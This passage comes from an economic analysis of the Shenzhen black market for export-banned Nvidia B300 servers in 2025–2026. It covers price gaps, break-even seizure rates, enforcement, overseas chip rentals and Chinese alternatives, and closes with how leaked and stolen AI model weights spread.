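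The price then climbed much faster. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the Shenzhen price at more than 15 million yuan in September 2026 and more than 17 million on 10 October. On 9 November Downing reported $2.8 million. Later that month the Washington Post found B300 servers for sale in Shenzhen, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the top price at $3.4 million. In early December the South China Morning Post reported $3 million, according to 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

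| Date | Server | Price in China | US price | China ÷ US | Break-even seizure rate | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5m yuan (up to $489,000) | about $325,000 | 1.5 | 33% | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4m yuan ($550,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 | 9% | Reuters |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7m yuan ($1m) | $550,000 | 1.8 | 45% | Reuters |
| June 2026 | B300 | over 8m yuan ($1.1m) | $400,000 | 2.8 | 64% | Financial Times |
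| September 2026 | B300 | over 15m yuan ($2.2m) | $550,000 | 4.0 | 75% | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 | over 17m yuan ($2.5m) | $550,000 | 4.5 | 78% | Caijing |
| 9 November 2026 | B300 | $2.8m | $550,000 | 5.1 | 80% | Downing |
| Late November to early December 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4m | $500,000–600,000 | 5.5–6.2 | 82–84% | Washington Post, South China Morning Post |

The break-even rates ignore transport and fines. The July 2025 US price is calculated from the 50 per cent premium. Downing gave no US price, so that row uses the $550,000 that Reuters and Caijing both report. The US price range in the last row is calculated from press reports that a $3 million server cost five to six times the US price, and the calculations use the midpoint of that range.

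Reports differ on the US price. Reuters' sources put it at $550,000 in April, up from $500,000 in late 2025, while the Financial Times gave about $400,000 for the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server. The two may be describing different configurations. Which US price is used matters most when the gap between Chinese and US prices is small. In late 2025 the Chinese price was 10 per cent above Reuters' figure but 38 per cent above the Financial Times's. For a server priced at $3 million in China, using $400,000 instead of $550,000 only raises the break-even rate from 82 to 87 per cent.

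The Chinese prices conflict on the B300's price at the start of 2026. The 凤凰网 column *东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍* (2026) puts it at 7 million yuan, a price that Reuters did not report until April. Reuters and the Financial Times agree on 4 million yuan for late 2025, so the column's starting price is probably too high. Its latest Shenzhen quote, 23 million yuan (about $3.4 million) on 19 November, matches the top price that Ferreira reported a week later.

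### What the gap would pay for

At the November prices, a smuggler could spend $33 million on 60 servers in the United States, lose 49 of them (82 per cent) and still break even by selling the other 11. Adding some realistic costs lowers this break-even loss rate only modestly. Ordinary goods imported into mainland China from Hong Kong incur 13 per cent value-added tax. If a $3 million quote for a server includes that tax, the seller keeps about $2.65 million and breaks even with 79 per cent of shipments lost. Also spending $200,000 per server on transport, bribes and front companies would lower the rate to 72 per cent.

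Moving the server may cost far less than that. One broker told Caijing that he had taken two B300s from Japan to China in the spring and had thought 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) was a reasonable fee. He learned only later that the pair were worth more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen.

In a competitive market, a price of $3 million would mean that smugglers expected to lose about 82 per cent of their servers. Nothing suggests seizures on that scale, and the known ones in Malaysia were tiny. If the authorities seized one server in ten, the punishment would have to be equivalent to a fine of $21.5 million per seized server to remove the profit. Smugglers may pay a great deal to avoid prison, but one prison sentence usually covers a series of shipments.

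Prices in late 2025 support the same conclusion. The B300 then cost only $50,000 more in China than in the United States by Reuters' figures, or $150,000 more by the Financial Times'. Unless smugglers were losing money or buying well below the usual price, that difference covered their transport, bribes and expected losses. It's hard to believe that a year later those costs had risen to almost $2.5 million.

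A shortage of capable smugglers would explain part of the difference. Taiwanese prosecutors say in a statement cited by Caijing that a buyer needs Nvidia's approval and must declare how it will use the servers. For orders of eight or more, the manufacturer also inspects the site. The prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that a front company got past these checks with help from executives at the Taiwanese offices of Nvidia and Supermicro. A trader at a chip-services company told the magazine that the more regular channels sell at least 128 servers at a time. At $550,000 per server, the minimum order costs more than $70 million.

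Few people have that kind of money or those contacts, so those who do can charge well above their costs. Caijing concludes that the large profits go to intermediary companies outside mainland China, while most individual brokers earn nothing. In the ivory trade, too, a few organised groups handled most of the shipments.

### The crackdown of spring 2026

American enforcement became tougher in the winter of 2025–26. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, as the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Supermicro's co-founder was arrested on 19 March 2026. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which cut off routes traders had relied on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices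 rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

Prices had been climbing since early in the year, but Reuters' sources said they rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the sharp rise to brokers and shipping companies, who concluded that the trade had become riskier. That fits the model, in which the price depends on the losses smugglers expect. Arresting a few people can therefore raise the price before customs officers seize any more servers.

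The model also explains why prices fell a year earlier. B200 servers cost more than 4 million yuan when they first reached China in large quantities in mid-May 2025. By July, after a single distributor had received at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, the price was 3–3.5 million. The B300 premium was even lower that winter. Plentiful smuggled hardware had made renting a chip cheaper in China than in the United States, according to the Financial Times survey that Tom's Hardware summarises.

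The price gap was therefore small when smuggling was easiest and widened when smuggling became difficult. Using its size to measure the amount of smuggling would have given the wrong answer in both years.

### Rents rose less than sale prices

By June 2026, chip rents in China matched or exceeded American ones. The table converts the monthly rent for an eight-chip B300 server into an hourly price per chip, assuming the server is available all month. The last column comes from an index by Liquid Compute, a New York startup that tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, as reported in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

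| Date | Monthly rent in China | Rent in China per chip-hour | Liquid Compute index per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 120,000–150,000 yuan | $2.90–3.70 | $4.55 (November 2025) |
| April 2026 | up to 190,000 yuan | $4.80 | not reported |
| November 2026 | 400,000 yuan | $10.20 | $7.19 |

The April rent is from Reuters. The other two Chinese rents are from the 凤凰网 column, which calls for more caution. According to the column, customers in a hurry were paying 450,000 yuan. Contract lengths also differ, and short rentals usually cost more per hour than long ones.

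Even so, the gap is much larger for sale prices than for rents. In November, renting a B300 in China cost about 40 per cent more than the index price, while buying a server cost more than five times the American price. In April, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a server and rented it out for 190,000 a month would have recovered the price in 37 months, ignoring electricity and staff costs. At 23 million yuan and 400,000 a month, it would take 58 months. At the American price and the index rent, it would take 13 months.

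If the April relationship between price and rent still held, a rent of 400,000 yuan would justify a price of less than 15 million yuan, or about $2.2 million. Some buyers may pay more because they want control of their own hardware, expect prices to keep rising, or cannot find a server to rent. But investors who only wanted rental income had little reason to pay the prices quoted in late November.

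### After the rule of 19 November 2026

The remote-access rule restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, which should have raised demand for chips inside China and left spare chips elsewhere. Both seem to have happened. Rents for B300s in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November, according to 方. The Liquid Compute index fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The startup's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American ones.

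Owners also put hardware up for sale. Three people told CNBC that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two of the three said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule had directly caused the surge and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling.

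The rule cannot account for all of these price movements. Jain said rents were already falling in October. The B300's price in China had reached $2.8 million a week before the government announced the rule, so most of the rise since spring came before the announcement. Later quotes were 7–21 per cent higher, which may be a continuation of the earlier trend.

Spare servers abroad and high prices in Shenzhen give smugglers an obvious opportunity. Yet Shenzhen resellers told the South China Morning Post that they had no B300s left and that customers who needed something immediately had to take an H200, an H100 or even an A100. It was too early to tell whether the spare servers would reach these resellers. In the summer, sellers were quoting delivery times of four to twelve weeks, so most servers diverted after 19 November would not have arrived by early December. If Shenzhen prices fall in early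 2027 without new legal supply or a drop in demand, diversion will be a likely explanation.

The owners offered their chips through an open marketplace, even though buyers in Shenzhen were being quoted five times the American price. Some owners may be willing to sell to anyone, and nobody has published who bought the chips. But a company with loans, other customers and a need for more Nvidia chips has a lot to lose by smuggling. Only people who are willing to break the law and know how to do it can profit from the price gap.

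### Shortage, demand and the customs freeze

A worldwide shortage pushed prices up everywhere. Colette Kress of Nvidia said in November that demand far exceeded supply, and the index rent rose by 70 per cent between November 2025 and the end of October 2026. The American price of a server rose by only about 10 per cent between late 2025 and April, but an American buyer might have paid more than that price for immediate delivery, which is what a Shenzhen trader claims to offer. If the value of a server had risen as much as the index rent, an American buyer would have paid about $850,000 by the end of October. A $3 million quote would then be 3.5 times the American price rather than 5.5, and the break-even rate would be 72 per cent. The shortage can therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it.

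Chinese demand was growing quickly at the same time. Token usage, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose as much as six- or sevenfold at MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen between December 2025 and February–March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Pan and colleagues.

Prices for older and smaller products suggest that this growth mattered. The price of servers with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June 2026. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation chip popular with startups, went from 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. Both increases were larger in percentage terms than the B300's over roughly the same period. A crackdown on B300 smuggling would push some buyers towards older chips, but it would be odd for the prices of substitutes to rise more than the B300's. Buyers seem to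 have wanted almost any chip that could run a model.

China's own import controls also made chips scarcer. In January 2026, customs officers were holding H200s at the border. Eight-chip H200 servers cost about $330,000 on the black market, 50 per cent more than Nvidia's list price for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026). Washington had approved exports of the H200, so much of that premium was due to Beijing's controls. Reuters' sources thought that uncertainty over the H200 had pushed up the B300's price too.

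If the freeze were the main cause, prices should have eased when the first legal H200s arrived in August. Instead, the B300's price almost doubled between June and September. This is a weak test because so few chips arrived. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described the shipments as small and tightly controlled. Releasing the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be a much better test, since they would fill 75,000 servers.

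### Quotes without servers

Caijing's investigation gives good reasons to doubt the highest quotes. One broker flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He joined 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, and found that they were all brokers too. He came closest to a sale with an owner who would sell one server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. After two months he had not completed any deals.

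When many brokers advertise the same server, or one that doesn't exist, a reporter can collect many quotes for few actual servers. In 2025, some sellers offered testing, according to PC Gamer, but the broker in Caijing's account could not take his phone into the warehouse where he was supposed to see the server. Nobody authenticated the hardware behind the quotes of $3 million or more.

But real servers are traded too. Another broker counted at least four B300 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses on 3 September, along with eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. An investor told the magazine that her company's data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China, had 64 B300 servers, all rented to a large internet company.

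Buyers willing to wait paid much less than the price for immediate delivery. A contract from 8 September set a tax-inclusive price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery in Shenzhen within four to eight weeks, while servers available immediately cost more than 15 million. The contract price was about $1.5 million, which is 2.8 times the American price rather than four times, and gives a break-even rate of 64 per cent.

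The discount partly reflects the risk that the server would never arrive. A seller that broke the contract by selling the server to somebody else owed the buyer a refund with interest and a 30 per cent penalty. Breaking the contract would therefore be profitable whenever the seller could get more than about 13.4 million yuan elsewhere, and the market price had already passed that level when the contract was written. The first broker believed that every B300 available for immediate sale had come from a seller who broke an earlier contract. If he was right, the highest prices came from a small resale market, and most of the trade took place at lower prices agreed weeks before.

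The trader who provided the contract had quoted 9.06 million yuan a month earlier and described the difference as a rise of about a million yuan. It is unclear from the article whether the earlier quote included tax. If it did not, adding 13 per cent tax brings it to 10.24 million, and the price had hardly changed.

### Did fewer chips reach China?

The crackdown and growing demand both raised prices in 2026, so the wider gap alone does not reveal whether more or fewer chips arrived.

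Traders' reports suggest that supply fell in the spring, at least in the open market. Reuters described black-market supply as drying up, and by December the Shenzhen resellers had run out of B300s. Some companies responded to the price by looking for servers to rent. By autumn, traders thought the prices might deter buyers, according to 星島日報's *在深圳華強北市場 報價比美國高五倍* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 cites.

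An empty shop can also mean that customers are buying faster. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of $11 billion or more for 2026 has no comparable figure for 2025. The SemiAnalysis estimate is still large enough to suggest that a substantial trade survived the crackdown. Large buyers may also have arranged their own imports without going through Shenzhen's resellers, in which case the shortage there would make the fall in smuggling look larger than it was. Some chips only pass through Shenzhen, since one vendor there told the Washington Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

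The crackdown probably reduced the supply available to ordinary buyers in spring 2026. It is unknown whether China received fewer smuggled chips over the whole year than in 2025. Even a reliable price series could not answer that question without a count of the servers.

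## How do the supply of and demand for AI chips differ from those of other contraband?

A price gap as wide as the one in Shenzhen should attract new smugglers until competition narrows it, provided they can get more chips. How much buyers will pay depends on how badly they need the chips and what they could use instead. AI chips differ from refrigerants, timber and wildlife in all three respects.

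### One designer and a few factories

Restricted AI chips come from a handful of companies, chiefly Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Nobody else can make a B300, so smugglers can only divert servers that have already entered legal trade. By contrast, thousands of loggers and poachers supply the illegal timber and wildlife trades, and CFC smugglers could buy from factories in any country that still allowed production.

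Nvidia therefore has unusual power over supply. By 1 December 2026, it had told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The worldwide shortage also limits smugglers. A new B300 order takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to supply-chain sources cited in Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). A higher price in Shenzhen cannot quickly bring in newly made servers, so smugglers have to find a company that already owns some or is near the front of the queue.

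Nvidia has less reason than refrigerant producers to look for smugglers. Honeywell and Chemours lose sales to illegal gas, whereas Nvidia is paid for a server before anyone diverts it. During a shortage, diversion adds little to Nvidia's revenue because the company could sell the same server to somebody else. But if Nvidia discovered diversion, it could lose a customer and face tighter rules.

### Weight, value and serial numbers

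Servers are worth far more per kilogram than other contraband. The table is based on prices from the earlier cases and assumed weights of 140 kilograms for an eight-chip server and 850 kilograms for a cubic metre of hardwood.

| Product | Market | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzanian logs | Exports to Asia, 2007 | $0.56 |
| CFC-12 | United States, 1995 | $18 |
| Pangolin scales | Illegal markets in China and Vietnam | $450–650 |
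| Ivory, wholesale | China, 2020 | $1,500 |
| B300 server | Shenzhen, late November 2026 | $21,000 |

At such values, even air freight is a trivial cost. The total weight smuggled is also small. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill about 58,000 servers with a combined weight of roughly 8,200 tonnes. Even by the lowest estimate, a greater weight of CFC-12 was smuggled into the United States in 1994 alone.

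Unlike a cylinder of gas or a plank, a server has a serial number, which investigators could use to trace a seized server directly to its first buyer. Scientists needed DNA tests to link tusks from different ivory shipments. However, someone has to read the serial number, and American officials cannot enter a data centre in Guizhou to check it.

Smugglers may also take servers apart. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips from servers dismantled abroad and brought into China, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not comment. If it happened, the original server's serial number would no longer show where its chips went. Serial numbers probably help more in convicting middlemen than in stopping shipments.

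### What a large cluster needs

A smuggled can of CFC worked in any car with an older air conditioner, but a B300 server needs a data centre with enough power and cooling. The figures for the Supermicro case imply at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a cluster of 10,000 chips needs at least 12.5 megawatts, which is hard to conceal.

A Chinese owner has little need to hide the chips' power use, because China does not enforce the American restriction. Power use is more useful for checking whether a declared destination is false, as with OBON's servers in Thailand.

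China has also had enough buildings to house AI chips. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says that local authorities and companies announced more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. At least 150 were operating by the end of 2024, and some stood idle while developers with cash could not find enough advanced chips. The idle centres mostly held older chips or small, scattered groups of them, which are little use for training a leading model.

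Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's repairs and support, which should reduce what buyers will pay, just as the risk of impurities should reduce the price of smuggled gas. But the Shenzhen premium suggests that many buyers prefer an unsupported B300 to none.

### Why buyers want the chips

Garages that bought smuggled CFC-12 saved up to a dollar a pound compared with buying it legally. Chinese buyers of B300s pay several times the American price because they have no legal seller. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, according to Huxiu.

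How much a company will pay for AI chips depends on what it can earn or develop with them. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and closed sign-ups three days later because it was running short of computing power. A company that is turning away subscribers can pay a high price for another server, as long as the extra income covers it.

Competition pushes that price up. Tencent has been spending more on computing power to catch up with its Chinese rivals, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Its capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 53 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), 176 per cent more than a year earlier. *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to advance payments for computing power and data centres. *Tencent leases 100,000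 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the spending turned Tencent's cash flow negative. If falling behind a rival means losing customers, each company's purchases make chips more valuable to the others. This doesn't happen with refrigerants, because a garage gains nothing from holding more of them than its competitors.

Some government buyers may have even less choice, because a laboratory doing secret work might refuse to run it in a foreign data centre, however cheap the rent. In October 2026 a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

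Training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips of the same generation on one fast network, so a large developer cannot simply collect spare servers from dozens of brokers. This favours smugglers who can place large orders, which leave more evidence in shipping records. Developers can still use small lots of chips to run or adapt existing models.

The number of chips needed to train a new model is easy to overestimate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which are much weaker than Blackwells. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judged 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That judgement is more plausible for the larger models of 2026.

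Chips also lose value faster than ivory, which dealers can store for decades. If a chip is useful for four years, a six-month delay uses up an eighth of its working life. Buyers therefore pay extra for immediate delivery, and sellers have little reason to hold stock for long. A shortage can outweigh this loss of value, as it did when A100 prices tripled in early 2026. According to AsiaOne, traders were stockpiling restricted chips in November 2026 because they expected a crackdown. European importers similarly stockpiled HFCs before the 2018 quota cut.

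### How strongly do purchases respond to price?

To estimate the price elasticity of demand, researchers would need to know how many chips people bought at different prices while other conditions stayed the same. But the estimates of smuggled chips cover whole years in which demand was also growing. ChinaTalk counted the computing work done in China and got a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that total doesn't show how much compute people would use at another price.

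Sudden price rises suggest, though less strongly, that buyers could not quickly cut their purchases or find substitutes. Huxiu reports that the price of an A100 rose from about 40,000 yuan at the start of 2023 to almost 250,000, and that quotes for the H800 nearly doubled in the week after the October rules. But estimating an elasticity also requires quantities, and speculators may have caused part of the rise.

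Demand for smuggled chips can respond strongly to price even if demand for compute does not. Suppose Chinese developers need a fixed total amount of compute whatever it costs, and smuggled chips supply 16 per cent of it, as in ChinaTalk's estimate. Renting an additional 5 per cent of the total abroad would then reduce their need for smuggled chips by 31 per cent, and losing the same amount of rented compute would increase it by 31 per cent. Estimates of total demand for compute would not capture this effect.

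### Who rented chips abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The other trades have no close equivalent, because a supermarket in Italy, for example, cannot use refrigerant that stays in Turkey.

Early attempts to train models abroad were clumsy. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their suitcases because sending the data over the internet might have taken months. The drives held 80 terabytes of data for training a model on about 300 rented servers. Companies later trained models abroad remotely, brought the weights home and ran the models on chips in China.

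After the United States tightened its controls in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved training to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to the technology site TechSpot. Grunewald notes that Alibaba rented from Megaspeed and reportedly gave it a loan secured by Megaspeed's Malaysian business. IFP estimated that Chinese companies would be able to use about one million H100-equivalents remotely by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

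The table lists some of the deals. The hourly costs assume that the customer pays for every hour of the contract.

| Customer | Location | Chips | Contract | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai startup | Indonesia | about 2,300 Blackwells | — | — |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2,304 B200s | — | — |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion, probably three years | $3.04 |
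| Tencent | Southeast Asia | about 100,000, model undisclosed | $7 billion, five years | $1.60 |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | B300s, number undisclosed | $150 million | — |

Tan gives the price of Tencent's Japanese deal but not its length. According to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, had committed most of its first 15,000 chips to Tencent for three years. This appears to be the same deal. Datasection also had a $406 million, three-year contract supporting its purchase of 5,000 B200s. If the contract covers all of those chips, the price is $3.09 per chip-hour, close to the figure in the table.

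Tencent's cheaper deal was with the American company Oracle. Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, put its price 43 per cent below the standard rent for an H100. Neither company said which chips the deal covered, so the discount may partly reflect older hardware. Oracle cancelled the deal in November 2026 after American officials objected, and Moonshot reportedly gave up its Indonesian lease.

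### Does renting limit the price of a smuggled server?

A company choosing between a rented and a smuggled server can compare the rent with the cost of ownership. Let R be the yearly rent for an equivalent server abroad, o the yearly cost of running a server in China and L the number of years it will be useful. Let v be the extra value to the company of having the hardware at home. Ignoring interest and any resale value, the most it should pay is:

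highest worthwhile price = L × (R − o) + v

The table assumes that a server lasts four years and costs $50,000 a year to run, and that having it in China is worth nothing extra. Two of the rents are from the Liquid Compute index, and the other is from Tencent's Japanese deal.

| Date and source of rent | Yearly rent, eight chips | Highest worthwhile price | B300 price in China |
|---|---|---|---|
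| Late 2025, Tencent's deal (B200) | $213,000 | $650,000 | $550,000 |
| Late 2025, index (B300) | $319,000 | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
| November 2026, index (B300) | $504,000 | $1.8 million | $3 million |

In late 2025, a smuggled B300 server cost less than four years of rent, even at Tencent's long-term price. Tencent's deal was for the somewhat weaker B200, which makes the smuggled B300 look like even better value. This helps explain why Chinese companies kept buying smuggled chips when they could rent legally.

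A year later, the Chinese price was $1.2 million above the limit. At the index rent, a server would have to last 6.6 years to be worth $3 million. Some buyers may value having the hardware at home very highly, but many probably could not rent at the index price.

A legal alternative limits the price of contraband only if buyers can get enough of the alternative. Nvidia's quota for non-Chinese customers and Oracle's cancellation had restricted rentals before the remote-access rule took effect, but the data centres still existed. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Even if other customers were already using most of them, the million that China rented was a small part of that market, and political restrictions kept Chinese customers out more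 than a lack of hardware did.

Companies that need only a few servers can still rent below the rule's threshold. If they can find a willing data centre, they have little reason to pay $3 million for a B300 server unless they need it in China. This is another reason to doubt that many servers sold at the highest prices quoted in Shenzhen.

### Why renting is an imperfect substitute

Rented chips have drawbacks, which the formula includes in v. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, delays in cross-border communication, queues and less freedom to customise the system. Large contracts also tie up money. Tencent would have paid Oracle about 30 per cent in advance, and Tan says Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often commit for five to seven years.

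In its estimate of Chinese compute, ChinaTalk warned that communication delays probably made overseas chips unsuitable for large-scale training. A reader replied that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Delays evidently did not stop Alibaba and ByteDance from training large models after they moved to Southeast Asia, which partly supports the reader. Data rules may matter more for companies that want to train on Chinese customers' records.

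Renting from an American company also means that the US government could monitor the customer. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because American intelligence agencies have greater powers at home. Smuggled servers also offer insurance against rule changes, since a government can end a rental overnight but a server in Shenzhen will keep working.

### Chinese-made chips

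Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while China legally received around a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of those were weaker models designed to comply with American rules, yet Chinese companies still ordered them in large numbers.

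DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's newer Ascend 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A buyer who cared only about speed would need about 1,670 of them to replace 1,000 H100s. Each would be worth at most 60 per cent of an H100's price to that buyer, and less once the buyer pays for the extra power, networking and software work. Because an H100's price in China includes the smuggling premium, export controls let Huawei charge more than it could if Nvidia were free to compete.

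Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train its R2 model on Ascend chips. The project ran into unstable hardware, software problems and slow communication between chips, and DeepSeek repeatedly delayed the release. By 2026 DeepSeek was able to run the later stages of training for V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. When it launched V4 in April, it said that a shortage of advanced compute limited the service and that prices would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in quantity later in the year.

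Chinese chips are therefore becoming a better substitute, but supply is still limited. The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's factories (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). People in the industry told Yicai Global that supplies could suffer in the short term, depending on enforcement and Chinese factories' capacity (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*). The rule thus restricts both main alternatives to smuggled chips, renting Nvidia hardware and buying Chinese chips, which should increase the premium on smuggled chips until Chinese factories catch up.

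### Getting more from weaker chips

Better software can partly replace better hardware. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, then a leading open-weight model, on the H20, a chip it could buy legally. The model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, which saves computation. Tencent also did many calculations with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which can speed up training by up to 2.5 times on some chips. It split the model across many chips to use their combined memory.

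Sources disagree about how large a handicap Tencent overcame in using the H20. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of an H100's. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, as almost six times as powerful as the H20. By that estimate, Tencent needed nearly six times as many H20s as H100s to do the same number of calculations per second. The difference matters less for tasks that depend on memory, because the H20 has more memory than a standard H100.

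Running models can also become more efficient. Alibaba Cloud says that sharing chips between models cut its use of Nvidia chips by 82 per cent (*Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*). Sharing helps most when a company offers many models that each receive few requests, so the saving would not apply to a popular chatbot.

Efficiency gains do not necessarily reduce smuggling. If software doubles what each chip can do and chip prices stay the same, the cost of AI services falls by half. Companies then need 29 per cent fewer chips if the price elasticity of demand for those services is 0.5, but 41 per cent more if it is 1.5, because customers use so much more AI. A100 prices rose in 2026 as token usage multiplied, which suggests that use was growing faster than efficiency.

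### Does price matter to buyers who need capability?

The price gap matters even if Chinese developers want chips for what they can do and will pay almost anything for them. Smugglers take the risk to profit from the difference between American and Chinese prices, and buyers who are determined to have chips widen that difference.

Cost also affects how developers choose to obtain compute. Tencent had agreed to pay Oracle $7 billion to lease 100,000 chips for five years, with power and maintenance included. At the Shenzhen price of about $2.5 million per server in October 2026, the same money would have bought some 22,000 smuggled chips. The leased chips may have been weaker than the smuggled B300s, but even a company desperate for computing power has reason to prefer the lease.

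This example does not show the effect of price alone, because Tencent might have avoided smuggled servers for legal reasons even if they had been cheap. Politics also affects whether companies choose domestic chips. Chinese authorities asked technology companies to consider domestic chips before buying H200s, according to Asia Times, and officials from Guangdong visited Tencent to urge it to support Chinese suppliers. The low price of smuggled B300s in late 2025 is better evidence, since companies could then save money by buying a smuggled B300 instead of renting legally.

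The company that uses a smuggled chip may not be the one that buys it. According to Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald, an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold one set of banned Nvidia servers in China to a drone distributor, which rents them to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Moonshot wanted the servers for their capability, while the drone distributor needed the rent to cover the purchase price.

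## Do price gaps explain how model weights spread?

A smuggler who sells a server no longer has it, but someone who sells a copy of an AI model's weights still has the file. Each buyer can also copy and resell it, so anyone trying to profit from unlicensed weights risks competing with their own customers.

Unlicensed weights have spread because people with legitimate copies leaked them, intruders stole them, and users of open-weight models broke the licence. In the best-documented cases, there is little sign that anyone paid for a copy.

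### Leaks by people with legitimate copies

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a single website. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating. By mid-March, a programmer had published free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and let most companies use it commercially.

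The other well-known leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. He did not demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral.

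Both uploaders gave the weights away. They took a legal risk, and in the Miqu case somebody risked a job, with no price gap to profit from. The smuggling model doesn't cover suppliers like these, because in it people break the law only if they expect to profit.

### Weights stolen by intruders

In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures. Its image model soon circulated as a free torrent.

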